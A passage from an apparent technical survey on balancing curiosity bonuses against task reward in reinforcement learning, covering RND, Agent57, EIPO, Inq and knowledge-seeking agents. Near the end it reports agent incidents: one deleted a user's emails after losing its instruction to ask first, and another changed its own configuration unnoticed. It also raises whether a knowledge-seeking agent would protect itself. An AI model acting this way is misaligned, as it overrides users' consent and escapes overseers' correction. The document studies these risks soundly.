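Tuning β by hand is difficult because a designer rarely knows in advance how much bonus an environment will offer. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) point out that the policy that maximises the weighted sum of task reward and bonus may not maximise task reward. They built a small map with a task reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where red dots appeared in new random places every episode. Random network distillation (RND) kept rewarding agents for the dots, and agents with this bonus did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

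Chen and colleagues then compared agents trained with the RND bonus to agents trained without it on 61 Atari games, using the single bonus weight that worked best across games. The probability that RND scored higher was 0.49 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The bonus greatly improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt it in James Bond.

When Chen and colleagues tried several weights for the curiosity bonus in James Bond, a high one did better than a low one. A weight that made the bonus and the game's own reward about equal in size improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yar's Revenge. A designer therefore can't assume that a smaller bonus is safer.

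Another common method is to let β fade. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the weight at step t as

β_t = β₀(1 − κ)ᵗ

where β₀ is the starting weight and κ is the decay rate. In the worked example, with β₀ = 2 and κ = 0.01, the weight falls below 1 after 69 steps. The agent then leaves the noise source and goes to work, having lost about 50 of the 100 points. The schedule would pull it away from a useful store of information just as surely, and it can't help an agent that has already gone through the locking door.

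In Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, an exploration bonus with a fading weight did better than one with a constant weight. Their proposed method also shifted from exploration to the task during training in most games. But in Carnival it moved towards exploration near the end, and the score jumped at about the same time. An agent whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule would probably have missed that gain.

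Some bonuses fade without a schedule, because novelty wears off. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) object that the agent then has no reason to return to a familiar place, even one that leads somewhere unexplored. The designer has to match how fast the bonus fades to how fast the agent learns. A reward for learning progress can recover by itself. When Hou and colleagues ran their method on Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus declined as exploration slowed, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a region it had never seen.

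### Two value estimates

Many agents learn with the help of a *value estimate*, a network's prediction of the return from the current state. Because the return is a sum of rewards, it splits into a task part and a curiosity part. Burda and colleagues gave their RND agent a separate estimate for each:

V = V_E + V_I

where V_E is the expected task return and V_I the expected curiosity return. Each can then have its own discount factor and its own treatment of the end of a game.

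Burda and colleagues describe a player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If the curiosity return stops at "game over", a player who fails seems to lose every future discovery, which makes her too cautious. They therefore let this return continue into the next game. The task return should still stop at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately lose, and repeat this endlessly.

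The agent used a discount factor of 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for curiosity, and gave the task reward twice the weight of the rescaled curiosity bonus. Raising the task's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results on Montezuma's Revenge, but raising curiosity's too made them worse. When both returns were counted only up to the end of the game, estimating them separately did slightly worse than estimating them together. Separate estimates therefore seem to help because they allow the two returns to be treated differently.

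The table shows the final average scores on six Atari games that are hard to explore. The forward-model bonus rewards errors in predicting the random features of the next observation.

| Game | No bonus | Forward-model bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
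| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the best RND agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. One longer run visited all 24 and completed the level. With the forward-model bonus, the agent scored far less than with no bonus, because it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, so the agent could never predict which side of the boundary it would end up on. The boundary therefore acted as an unintended noise source, like the one in the worked example.

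RND also had the opposite problem, a bonus too weak to compete with the task reward. The last room of the level is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys for six doors, and each key works only once, so the agent has to save two keys and forgo the immediate reward for opening two easier doors. Burda and colleagues found that the curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for that loss, and that the agent rarely found the strategy by chance.

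Using separate discount factors doesn't necessarily protect the task either. Suppose the task in the worked example has a discount factor of 0.999 and the bonus keeps 0.99. The task is then worth 1,000 points and the noise source, with β = 2, only 200. But at each step the agent gets 2 points for watching the noise and 1 for working, and it has the same choice at the next step whichever it picks. An agent that improves its policy one action at a time will still end up watching the noise.

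### Many weights at once

Never Give Up, the agent that Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues built at DeepMind, has a bonus that is meant never to disappear. It is

r_i = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

where r_episodic is high for an observation unlike any other in the current episode, and α is an RND measure of how new the observation is over the agent's whole life. When everything has become familiar, α no longer adds anything, but r_episodic starts afresh with each episode. An agent trained on one weighted sum would therefore remain distracted for good.

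They trained one network to estimate the value of every action under a range of curiosity weights, from β = 0 up to a maximum. Policies with different weights collect experience, all of which trains this network. The designer can then turn curiosity off by using the policy for β = 0. In the worked example, this policy keeps working whatever the curious policies do, so the noise source slows training but doesn't lower the final score.

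This arrangement suits a simulator, where many copies of the agent can run at the same time. If a single robot follows its most curious policy through the locking door, switching to β = 0 afterwards can't undo that.

Badia and colleagues report that Never Give Up doubled the performance of its base agent, R2D2, on the hard-exploration games. It averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where RND had found no positive reward. Its median score over 57 Atari games was 1,344%, on a scale where 100% is the human benchmark. In Surround, however, it played about as badly as a random policy, while R2D2 achieved the best possible score.

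In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) suspected that Never Give Up wasted effort by collecting the same amount of experience with each weight, although some games need much more exploration than others. Before each episode, their new agent chooses one of 32 policies, each with its own pair of weight and discount factor. It favours those with high recent task scores, with some allowance for those it has tried less often. A policy that spends its episodes watching noise scores nothing, so the agent soon uses it less. Until some policy finds a task reward, though, all of them score the same and the agent has no basis for choosing.

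Agent57 also uses two separate networks, one for the task value and one for the curiosity value, and adds their outputs as Q_E + βQ_I. The agent still maximises the same thing, but each network can adjust to the size and noisiness of its own reward. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, adds that the separation can help when the bonus is poorly aligned with the task. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. These included Surround, which doesn't require curiosity, so curiosity need not hurt the final score in such a game if the agent can learn to turn it down.

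Yuan and colleagues used a similar selection method to choose between three bonuses and no bonus. They tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels so that an agent can't succeed by memorising them. Using any one bonus throughout training gave a lower overall score than using none. An agent with the selector had a 67% probability of beating the agent without a bonus. The selector chose no bonus for 34% of training in BigFish, 59% in Miner and 67% in Ninja. In Chaser and StarPilot it used the same bonus throughout. The agent with the selector learned more slowly at first, while the estimates of task return were still poor.

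Most of these measurements date from 2018 to 2023. In 2025, Hou and colleagues tested Never Give Up on Montezuma's Revenge, using their own implementation because there was no official one. It earned no task reward in 50 million steps, which may be due to their implementation or the short run as much as the method. As in their MountainCar test, they compared it only with other curiosity rewards, so the results don't show whether an agent would have done better without one.

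### The task as a constraint

Chen and colleagues' own method asks for the most curious policy among those that do the task as well as possible. Write J_E(π) for the task return of a policy π, and J(π) for its return from both rewards together. The aim is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_E(π) = max J_E

In the worked example, this constraint rules out the noise source at any β. It also rules out the store of information, because ten steps of reading lower the task return from 100 to about 90.4. A perfect maximiser under this constraint explores only where exploring does not lower the task return.

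In practice, nobody knows the best possible task return while the agent is still learning. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), estimates it with a second policy trained for the task alone. The main policy maximises its return from

(1 + α)r_E + r_I

minus α times the task-only policy's return. A larger α makes the bonus matter less, with the same effect as a weight of 1/(1 + α) on curiosity. The algorithm works in rounds:

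1. The main policy collects experience, from which the task-only policy learns, until the gap between their objectives stops shrinking.
2. The task-only policy collects experience, from which the main policy learns, until that gap stops growing.
3. The algorithm estimates how much task reward each policy earns. If the main policy earns less, α goes up and tightens the limit on curiosity. If it earns more, α goes down and loosens the limit.

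On the map with the red dots, α fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off once the agent had found the rewarding spot, and rose after about a million. On the 61 Atari games, EIPO with the RND bonus had a 0.65 probability of beating the agent without a bonus, compared with 0.49 for plain RND. It had a 0.59 probability of beating an agent whose bonus weight faded during training.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the method behind these gains lowered scores on the hard games. On the games where RND beat training without a bonus, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's, but the confidence intervals were so wide that they hardly rule out a lower score. The gains were less consistent when the team replaced RND with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and kept the same settings, so EIPO may still need some tuning for each type of bonus. The constraint also depends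 on the quality of the task-only policy. If that policy is stuck on a poor strategy, it is easy to match, and a main policy that watches noise may satisfy the constraint.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping is a way to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. Suppose the library in a building has a potential of 10 and every other room 0, with γ = 0.99. Entering the library earns 9.9 points, each further step inside costs 0.1, and leaving costs 10. If the agent enters, stays for ten more steps and leaves, the discounted sum is 9.9 − 0.95 − 8.95, which is 0.

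The same happens on any route. In the discounted sum, the +γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s′) from the next, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy therefore gets the same total shaping reward, provided the potentials are bounded and the process runs forever. If episodes end, the final state needs a potential of 0. The shaping can make a good policy easier to find, since the agent is rewarded as soon as it enters the library, but a perfect maximiser will act as it would have without the shaping.

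Yuan and colleagues, citing a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, warn that intrinsic rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. This is because most curiosity bonuses are never cancelled out. A visit-count bonus rewards the agent for entering a new room and doesn't subtract that reward when it leaves. A policy that visits more rooms therefore collects a larger total bonus, and with a large enough β it can score higher than one that does the task better.

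Rewards for information gain come closer to cancelling, since without a discount their total depends only on the overall fall in uncertainty. But the agent keeps that total, so a policy that ends up with more information still earns more. To restore the guarantee, a designer could set Φ to the number of bits of information the agent has and apply the formula for F. The agent would then earn nearly 1 point for each new bit and lose 0.01 points per step for every bit it already had. In the long run, these losses would cancel everything it had earned by learning.

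A designer therefore can't have both this guarantee and an agent that values knowledge for its own sake. The guarantee is worth having if curiosity is only meant to help with the task, but if the agent is meant to learn things its task doesn't require, the bonus has to change which policy is best.

### Letting information gain decide when to explore

Two theoretical agents, BayesExp and Inq, switch between acting to maximise expected task reward and acting to gain information, instead of adding the two rewards together. Like a knowledge-seeking agent, both have Bayesian beliefs about their environment.

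*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts. The agent calculates how much information it can expect to gain from its best exploring policy. If this exceeds a threshold ε, it follows that policy for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the discounted future remains. Otherwise, it works on the task. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent becomes willing to explore for smaller expected gains in information.

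In the worked example, BayesExp ignores the noise source, which offers no information, but goes to the store of 10 bits. With ε = 0.1, its burst of exploration lasts for the effective horizon of 230 steps, although reading the store takes only ten. If the agent can't work during the burst, it loses about 90 of the 100 points. Under this rule, the agent doesn't compare the information with the value of the task, so it would also leave a task that gave 1,000 points per step.

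*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq decides at every step whether to explore, rather than committing to a burst of exploration. It considers *expeditions*, plans of every length for gaining as much information as possible, including plans it could have started several steps earlier. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expedition's expected information gain. Otherwise, it takes the action that is best for the task.

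Inq seldom finishes a long expedition because it has to choose the expedition again at every step. Cohen and colleagues accept this apparent inefficiency because an agent that had to finish every long expedition would keep losing large amounts of task reward, no matter how much it had already learned.

Inq is provably asymptotically optimal in a strong sense. In any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, Inq's expected future reward approaches the best still possible, with probability 1. The proof requires that the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted. The known guarantee for BayesExp is weaker and covers only the average over the agent's lifetime. Under either guarantee, an agent can still ruin its prospects early on and then do as well as it can with what is left.

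Inq isn't computable when it considers every computable environment, but it can run with a limited set of environments. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version in mazes where one cell gave a reward 75% of the time. In 10-by-10 grids, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which picks one plausible environment at random and acts as if it were real. In 20-by-20 grids, Inq and BayesExp again did about equally well, and both beat Thompson sampling. The mazes contain little to learn except where the reward is, so they don't test how Inq or BayesExp behaves when there is a lot to learn that is irrelevant to the task.

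Aslanides and colleagues ran agents with only one of the two motives in similar mazes. In one run, an agent rewarded purely for information found the reward cell within 36 steps, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. An agent that maximised expected reward sometimes settled at a cell that gave less reward, because it never found the better one. BayesExp and Inq are attempts to avoid both outcomes. As Inq has less left to learn, its probability of exploring falls towards zero, and it spends nearly all its time on the task.

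## Judging whether exploration will continue

Unlike Inq, an agent rewarded only for curiosity has no other task to pursue when it stops finding new things, so its designer needs to know how long it will keep finding them. The 2018 *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* gave some reason for optimism.

### Playing without a score

The study's 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robots and two versions of a 3D maze. The agents earned rewards only for prediction error. They never saw the score and received no signal when a game ended. The researchers used the score only to measure what the agents had learned.

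In a first comparison on eight Atari games and Mario, raw pixels worked badly everywhere and variational autoencoder features were somewhat unstable. The researchers therefore ran the full Atari set with inverse-dynamics features and random features. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a random player in 75% of the games, and agents with random features in 70%. Both kinds of agent could apply what they had learned on Mario's first level to the second, but only those with inverse-dynamics features could also apply it to the third, where the colours change from day to night.

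Mario agents got much further when 2,048 copies of the game ran in parallel instead of 128. The agents discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In two-player Pong, curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, and the rallies grew longer until they broke the emulator. The background colours then changed at random and the paddles stopped responding.

The researchers suggest that game design explains much of this, because designers arrange a game to draw the player forward. In Mario, the way to new scenery is also the way to the end of the level. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, each hit scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent can already predict. Curiosity and the score therefore favour the same behaviour in these games. In games where they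 don't, curious agents can score worse than a random player, as they did in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

Pong has no levels or scenery, but a missed ball brings back a familiar serve, so a curious player also earns more reward by keeping the rally going. The robots' behaviour is harder to explain this way. A four-legged robot that was free to move in any direction developed something like a walk, and another agent learned to hit two balls with a paddle. An agent rewarded for prediction error can evidently learn some control of a body even when no designer has laid out a path for it to follow.

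None of this shows that exploration would have continued. Mario has a fixed number of levels, and a longer rally may contain nothing new.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards using a newer kind of agent, which learns a model of its environment and can practise inside it. The intrinsic reward alone determined what the agent explored. A separate policy then trained inside the model on predicted task rewards, and was scored on how well it did the task. These scores therefore measure how useful the collected experience was, whereas the 2018 scores measure what the curious policy itself did.

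On 25 tasks in controlling simulated bodies, many of the intrinsic rewards produced agents that did as well as agents trained on the task. The exception was Craftax Classic, a game like Minecraft where the player has to gather materials and combine them into tools. There the agent with the best intrinsic reward reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score after 5 million steps, and many of the rewards not based on curiosity gave no benefit. Craftax also has a designed sequence of achievements, so having one isn't always enough for curiosity to match training on the task. Curiosity seems to do worse than task training when progress depends on combining discoveries in the right order.

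The experience was still useful as preparation. After 500,000 steps of practice on the Craftax task, an agent that had first explored with the Never Give Up reward scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The second agent needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the first had already explored for 5 million steps, so curiosity saved effort only if steps without a task reward take less effort than steps with one.

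### Why information gain runs out

Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent considers 1,024 worlds equally likely. The entropy of its starting beliefs, or *prior*, is

H = −Σ w × log₂ w = log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

where w is the probability of each world. Expected information gains add up to the expected fall in this entropy, so after n steps the expected total is

E[total gain] = H(prior) − E[H(beliefs after n steps)]

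Entropy can't be negative, so the total is at most H(prior), here 10 bits. No policy can get around this, however clever it is.

The bound limits how much the agent can learn, but not how long that takes. If each observation rules out half of the remaining worlds, the agent finishes after ten steps. If it can only test one world at a time, its first test has an expected gain of about 0.011 bits, and it may need 1,023 tests. But at most 1,000 steps can each have an expected gain of 0.01 bits or more, so learning must eventually become rare or very slow.

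The 10 bits are an average, and a single run can exceed them. The prior for the biased coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but heads followed by tails earns the agent 0.53 + 0.74 = 1.27 bits.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses this bound to prove that an agent explores only a limited amount. Its probability of exploring is at most a fixed multiple of the information it expects to gain, so exploration must die out as the expected gain does. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* also uses an entropy bound to prove that Inq explores less and less. These agents have a task to do, so the end of exploration is an advantage for them.

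The bound can fail if the real world is not among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the agent is sure that a coin comes up heads either 90% or 10% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each head moves its beliefs one step towards the first hypothesis, and each tail moves them one step back. Over 10,000 flips, its beliefs will return to even odds about 80 times on average, and each time the next flip gives it another 0.53 bits, so it gains far more than 1 bit from pure noise. The returns become rarer but never stop. If information gain continues long after it should have run out, the designer has reason to suspect that the agent's model is wrong.

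Surprise, unlike information gain, has no limit even when the hypotheses are right, because noise such as the TV in the 2018 maze keeps producing it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction between an agent that seeks entropy, which noise distracts, and one that seeks information. An agent that maximises surprise may therefore stay active forever, so its continued activity is not evidence that it is learning.

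### Worlds with more to learn

An agent can run out of information to gain even when the number of possible worlds is infinite. Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine has infinitely many possible worlds, but the prior over them has only 2 bits of entropy. Cohen and colleagues construct their agent's prior over environments to have finite entropy, so the information it expects to gain is limited from the start.

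A prior can also have infinite entropy. For example, an endless corridor could have a card behind every door, each red or green with equal probability and independent of the others. The agent can learn 1 bit per door forever, but no card helps it predict the next, so it would be doing little more than reading a list of random numbers.

The flashing lamp from the maze becomes equally attractive if the agent believes that the sequence of flashes was fixed in advance and considers every sequence equally likely. Each flash then gives it 1 bit of information about which world it is in. So the finite entropy that ends exploration also protects the agent from noise, and a designer who removes that limit needs another way to protect it.

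In a changing environment, whether an agent keeps learning also depends on what its hypotheses are about. Suppose that each night there is a 10% chance that somebody swaps the card behind a door for one of the other colour. An agent that looks every morning gets 0.47 bits of surprise on average. If its hypotheses are only about the rule for swapping, it has nothing more to learn once it knows the 10% chance. If they are also about which card is there today, it gains an average of 0.47 bits every morning. The first set of hypotheses would suit a robot meant to discover how a building works, and the second would suit one meant to keep checking the building.

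Other learning agents can make an environment change in less repetitive ways. A rival's behaviour depends on what it has already learned, partly from the agent itself. If the agent has a hypothesis that describes the rival's learning rule exactly, the entropy bound still applies, because the rule and the history together predict what the rival will do. But an agent can seldom represent a rival as complex as itself, so it may keep meeting behaviour that it can't predict and may not be able to learn from.

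### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness by what an outside observer can learn. A system produces a series of *artifacts*, such as designs, theorems or the successive policies of an agent in training. The observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The observer's expected error on artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts is ℓ(t, T).

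The system is *novel* if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore always meet something harder to predict later on. The system is *learnable* if, whenever t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

so that seeing more of the series always improves the prediction. An open-ended system has both properties.

A TV showing random static fails the test for novelty because, once the observer has learned how often each kind of pixel appears, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues then imagine a remote control that switches the TV to an arbitrary new kind of randomness. Each channel may be new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict it, so the series isn't learnable. The cards in the endless corridor aren't learnable for the same reason, although they supply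 unlimited information gain.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien who already knows everything about flight finds nothing new in them. The judgement also depends on the error measure, which sets the features of an artifact that the observer tries to predict. Hughes and colleagues use this choice of measure instead of a separate definition of "interesting". They require the measure to be chosen without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could make almost anything count as open-ended.

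They regard AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended within one game. It trained by playing against itself and kept finding strategies that were new to experts, who could learn from them. So training against a changing opponent can produce strategies that are both new and learnable, at least when the rules stay the same.

No finite test can show that a system will be open-ended forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks. Despite the number of tasks, its novelty began to level off after about a month, because both the tasks and the agent's network were limited.

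A designer can apply the definition by saving a copy of the observer's model every week. If last month's copy makes no larger errors on this week's artifacts than on last week's, novelty has probably stalled. If this week's copy predicts new artifacts no better than last month's copy, the system may be producing noise. Real results will be less regular than the definition, which requires every additional artifact to improve the observer's predictions. Hughes and colleagues note that a person reading through Wikipedia would eventually break this condition by forgetting earlier articles.

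### Generating environments and choosing goals

An agent eventually runs out of new things to learn in a fixed environment, so some researchers have the system produce new environments as it learns. POET (2019) is an early example. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, describe such systems as developing agents and environments together. The challenges become harder and more varied, and skills learned on one challenge can carry over to another. This works only as long as the generator can produce environments that teach the agent something, and most of the environments a program could generate would be too easy, impossible or pointless.

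Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's group works on agents that set their own goals and practise those on which they are making progress. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), the agent is a language model with 248 million parameters that acts in a small text world. Its goals range from picking up an object to feeding a carnivore, which requires growing a plant, feeding it to a herbivore and then feeding the herbivore to the carnivore. Of the agent's 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because a necessary object was missing, and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved carnivores.

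The agent chooses goals in proportion to

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C(g) is its estimated probability of achieving goal g. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 counts as 0.3, and so does a fall from 0.9 to 0.6, which sends the agent back to skills it is forgetting. Mastered and impossible goals both score 0.

Estimating C for every goal by repeated trials would take too long. MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict success from the wording of the goal, so practice on one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones. It was the only method without expert help that reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category within 500,000 episodes. A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster, largely because it could discard all the impossible goals together.

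On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average. A method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53, because it rated every new goal as impossible for the agent.

Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals during training. If the agent was making rapid progress on carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar and continued about as well as the method with expert groups. If progress had stopped on all goals, MAGELLAN had no such advantage. The agent then depends on the goals it picks at random, which eventually make up a fifth of its choices, so it tries a carnivore goal about once every 5,000 episodes. Learning progress is useful for choosing which skill to keep practising, but it is a poor guide to a skill the agent has never begun to acquire.

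MAGELLAN doesn't invent goals either. The researchers supplied both the original goals and the replacements, so an agent that mastered them all would have no progress left to seek. The researchers advise against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world, because they tested only small language models in a controlled environment.

### Asking a model what people find interesting

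When the supply of goals is unlimited, rewarding learning progress has a different weakness: an agent can keep learning trivial variations of one task. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is learnable, so the robot may never move on to anything else. They argue that all hand-written measures of novelty can be exploited in this way, because an agent can generate endless trivial differences that score as novel.

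OMNI asks a language model which tasks a person would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. It weights tasks by learning progress, then multiplies the weight of any task the language model labels boring by 0.001. The researchers tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting. They added 90 boring variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible tasks. The figures are medians over ten runs of 100 million steps, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

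| How the agent's tasks are chosen | Possible tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model's judgement (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

OMNI agents also learned more of the boring tasks than agents that followed learning progress alone, even though they avoided these trivial variations. An agent that knows how to make a pickaxe can probably collect extra stone without much practice.

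The test used GPT-3, which is now several generations old. The model did nearly as well as a perfect judge, but the researchers had defined what counted as boring, and the prompt included examples of how to choose. Recognising that "collect three wood" resembles "collect two wood" is also much easier than recognising a promising research question. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) objects that exploring agents judge what is interesting from their own history or with a language model, without comparing those judgements with what people select.

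In a further experiment, GPT-4 generated tasks for a simulated kitchen robot and wrote the code to check whether the robot had done them. This removes the fixed list of goals that limits MAGELLAN. But GPT-4 then determines both what is worth learning and what counts as success, so a blind spot in the model could affect both.

### Safety when the next result is unpredictable

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether people can control the creativity of an open-ended system productively and predictably. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because it would have to discover things people don't already know. They say that for it to be safe and useful, people must be able to understand those discoveries, and human observers must take priority over any others. An AI with a better memory than ours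 could keep finding its own results learnable long after people could no longer follow them.

Sheth and colleagues argue that developers should deal with the safety problems before deploying such systems. Their central argument is that a novel system, by definition, will always produce some later results that are harder for today's evaluator to predict, so a safety check made today may not cover them. They add that a system's alignment with human values can drift as the system changes, and that people may be unable to reproduce the path that led to a harmful result.

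Unpredictable results need not be harmful, however. An endless series of surprising chess problems, for example, would endanger nobody. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment. Learnability also helps evaluators, because those who keep watching can predict the next results better than those who stopped. The argument is therefore a good reason to repeat safety checks throughout a system's life, provided evaluators can keep up.

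Their formula for a failed safety check is weaker than their argument in words. It compares an acceptable result with a later, unacceptable one, but uses the observer's present estimate of risk for both. It therefore describes a danger the observer can already foresee, rather than the worrying cases, which nobody foresees.

The practical examples concern OpenClaw, a system of language-model agents that run for long periods. One agent lost its instructions to ask before acting when it compressed its memory, and it began deleting its user's emails. Another changed its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the effect on its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was maximising curiosity, and Sheth and colleagues present them only as forerunners of open-ended systems. The incidents are better evidence about agents that have long-term memory and can alter themselves than about the search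 for novelty.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. For example, they cite reports that OpenClaw gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and that an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public collection of add-on skills. This shows security lagging behind rapid growth, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable, since a better automatic check might make a system safer without slowing it down.

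Proposed safeguards include having lightweight monitors screen every result and pass doubtful ones to more careful reviewers, limiting how much more complex each result may be than the one before, and keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. The third conflicts most directly with open-endedness. If the safe region is finite and never changes, the agent will eventually exhaust it. Each time the designer enlarges the region, someone has to judge untried behaviour.

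## Whether an ideal knowledge-seeker would protect itself

The safeguards proposed for open-ended systems restrain the agent from outside. A knowledge-seeking agent may also have its own reason to be careful, because it cannot learn anything more once it is destroyed. Theorists have studied this possibility in agents with unlimited computing power. These agents plan perfectly, so any bad outcome must come from their goals or beliefs.

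### AIXI and its successors

Most of these agents are variants of AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of a maximally intelligent reward-seeker. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each environment ν the starting weight

w_ν = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A world with a 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a world with a 20-bit program. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with ξ, the weighted average of all the environments' predictions. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ. No computer can run it exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, add that it explores too little to overcome a biased prior, because it discounts the later rewards that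 exploration would bring.

AIXI also needs somebody to define its rewards. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, removed this "teacher" by giving the agent the sole aim of exploring its world completely. Such an agent doesn't have to balance exploration against exploitation, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out. One version of its score, which Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, used in 2011, is

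u = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total starting weight of the environments consistent with the history h. In a deterministic world, each observation eliminates the environments that predicted something else. If there are 1,024 equally likely worlds and ten observations each rule out half of those remaining, the score rises from −1 to about −0.001. A close relative, the entropy-seeking agent, maximises

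V_H = −Σ ξ(e) × log₂ ξ(e)

where the sum runs over every sequence of observations e that it might see in its remaining lifetime.

Chance defeats both versions, as it does any reward for surprise. Ten flips of a fair coin earn the entropy-seeker ten bits, although it learns nothing from them. The successor, KL-KSA, comes from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. It maximises expected information gain:

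V_I = Σ w_ν Σ ν(e) × log₂ [ν(e)/ξ(e)]

where the outer sum runs over environments and the inner one over sequences of observations. If every environment gives the coin the same odds, ν(e) equals ξ(e), the logarithm is zero and the flips are worth nothing.

Splitting the logarithm shows how the two agents are related:

V_I = V_H − Σ w_ν H(ν)

Here H(ν) is the entropy of the observations in environment ν. KL-KSA therefore subtracts the randomness that would remain if it knew which world it was in. If every world in the class is deterministic, there is no such randomness, and the two agents behave identically.

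### Actions it never takes

Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. By contrast, a reward-seeker that finds a good reward behind the left of two doors may use that door forever and never improve its beliefs about the right one. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI learns how much reward its own policy gets, but in general doesn't learn what other actions would have led to.

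For KL-KSA, opening the right door has a positive expected gain as long as environments with substantial weight disagree about what is behind it. Over time, the expected gain from its best plan falls towards zero, so the gain from every other plan does too, including plans the agent never carries out. The environments that still have substantial weight must then agree about what each plan would produce, and their prediction is right because the true environment is one of them. The agent may not need to open the door if a window or a general rule about the building reveals what is behind it.

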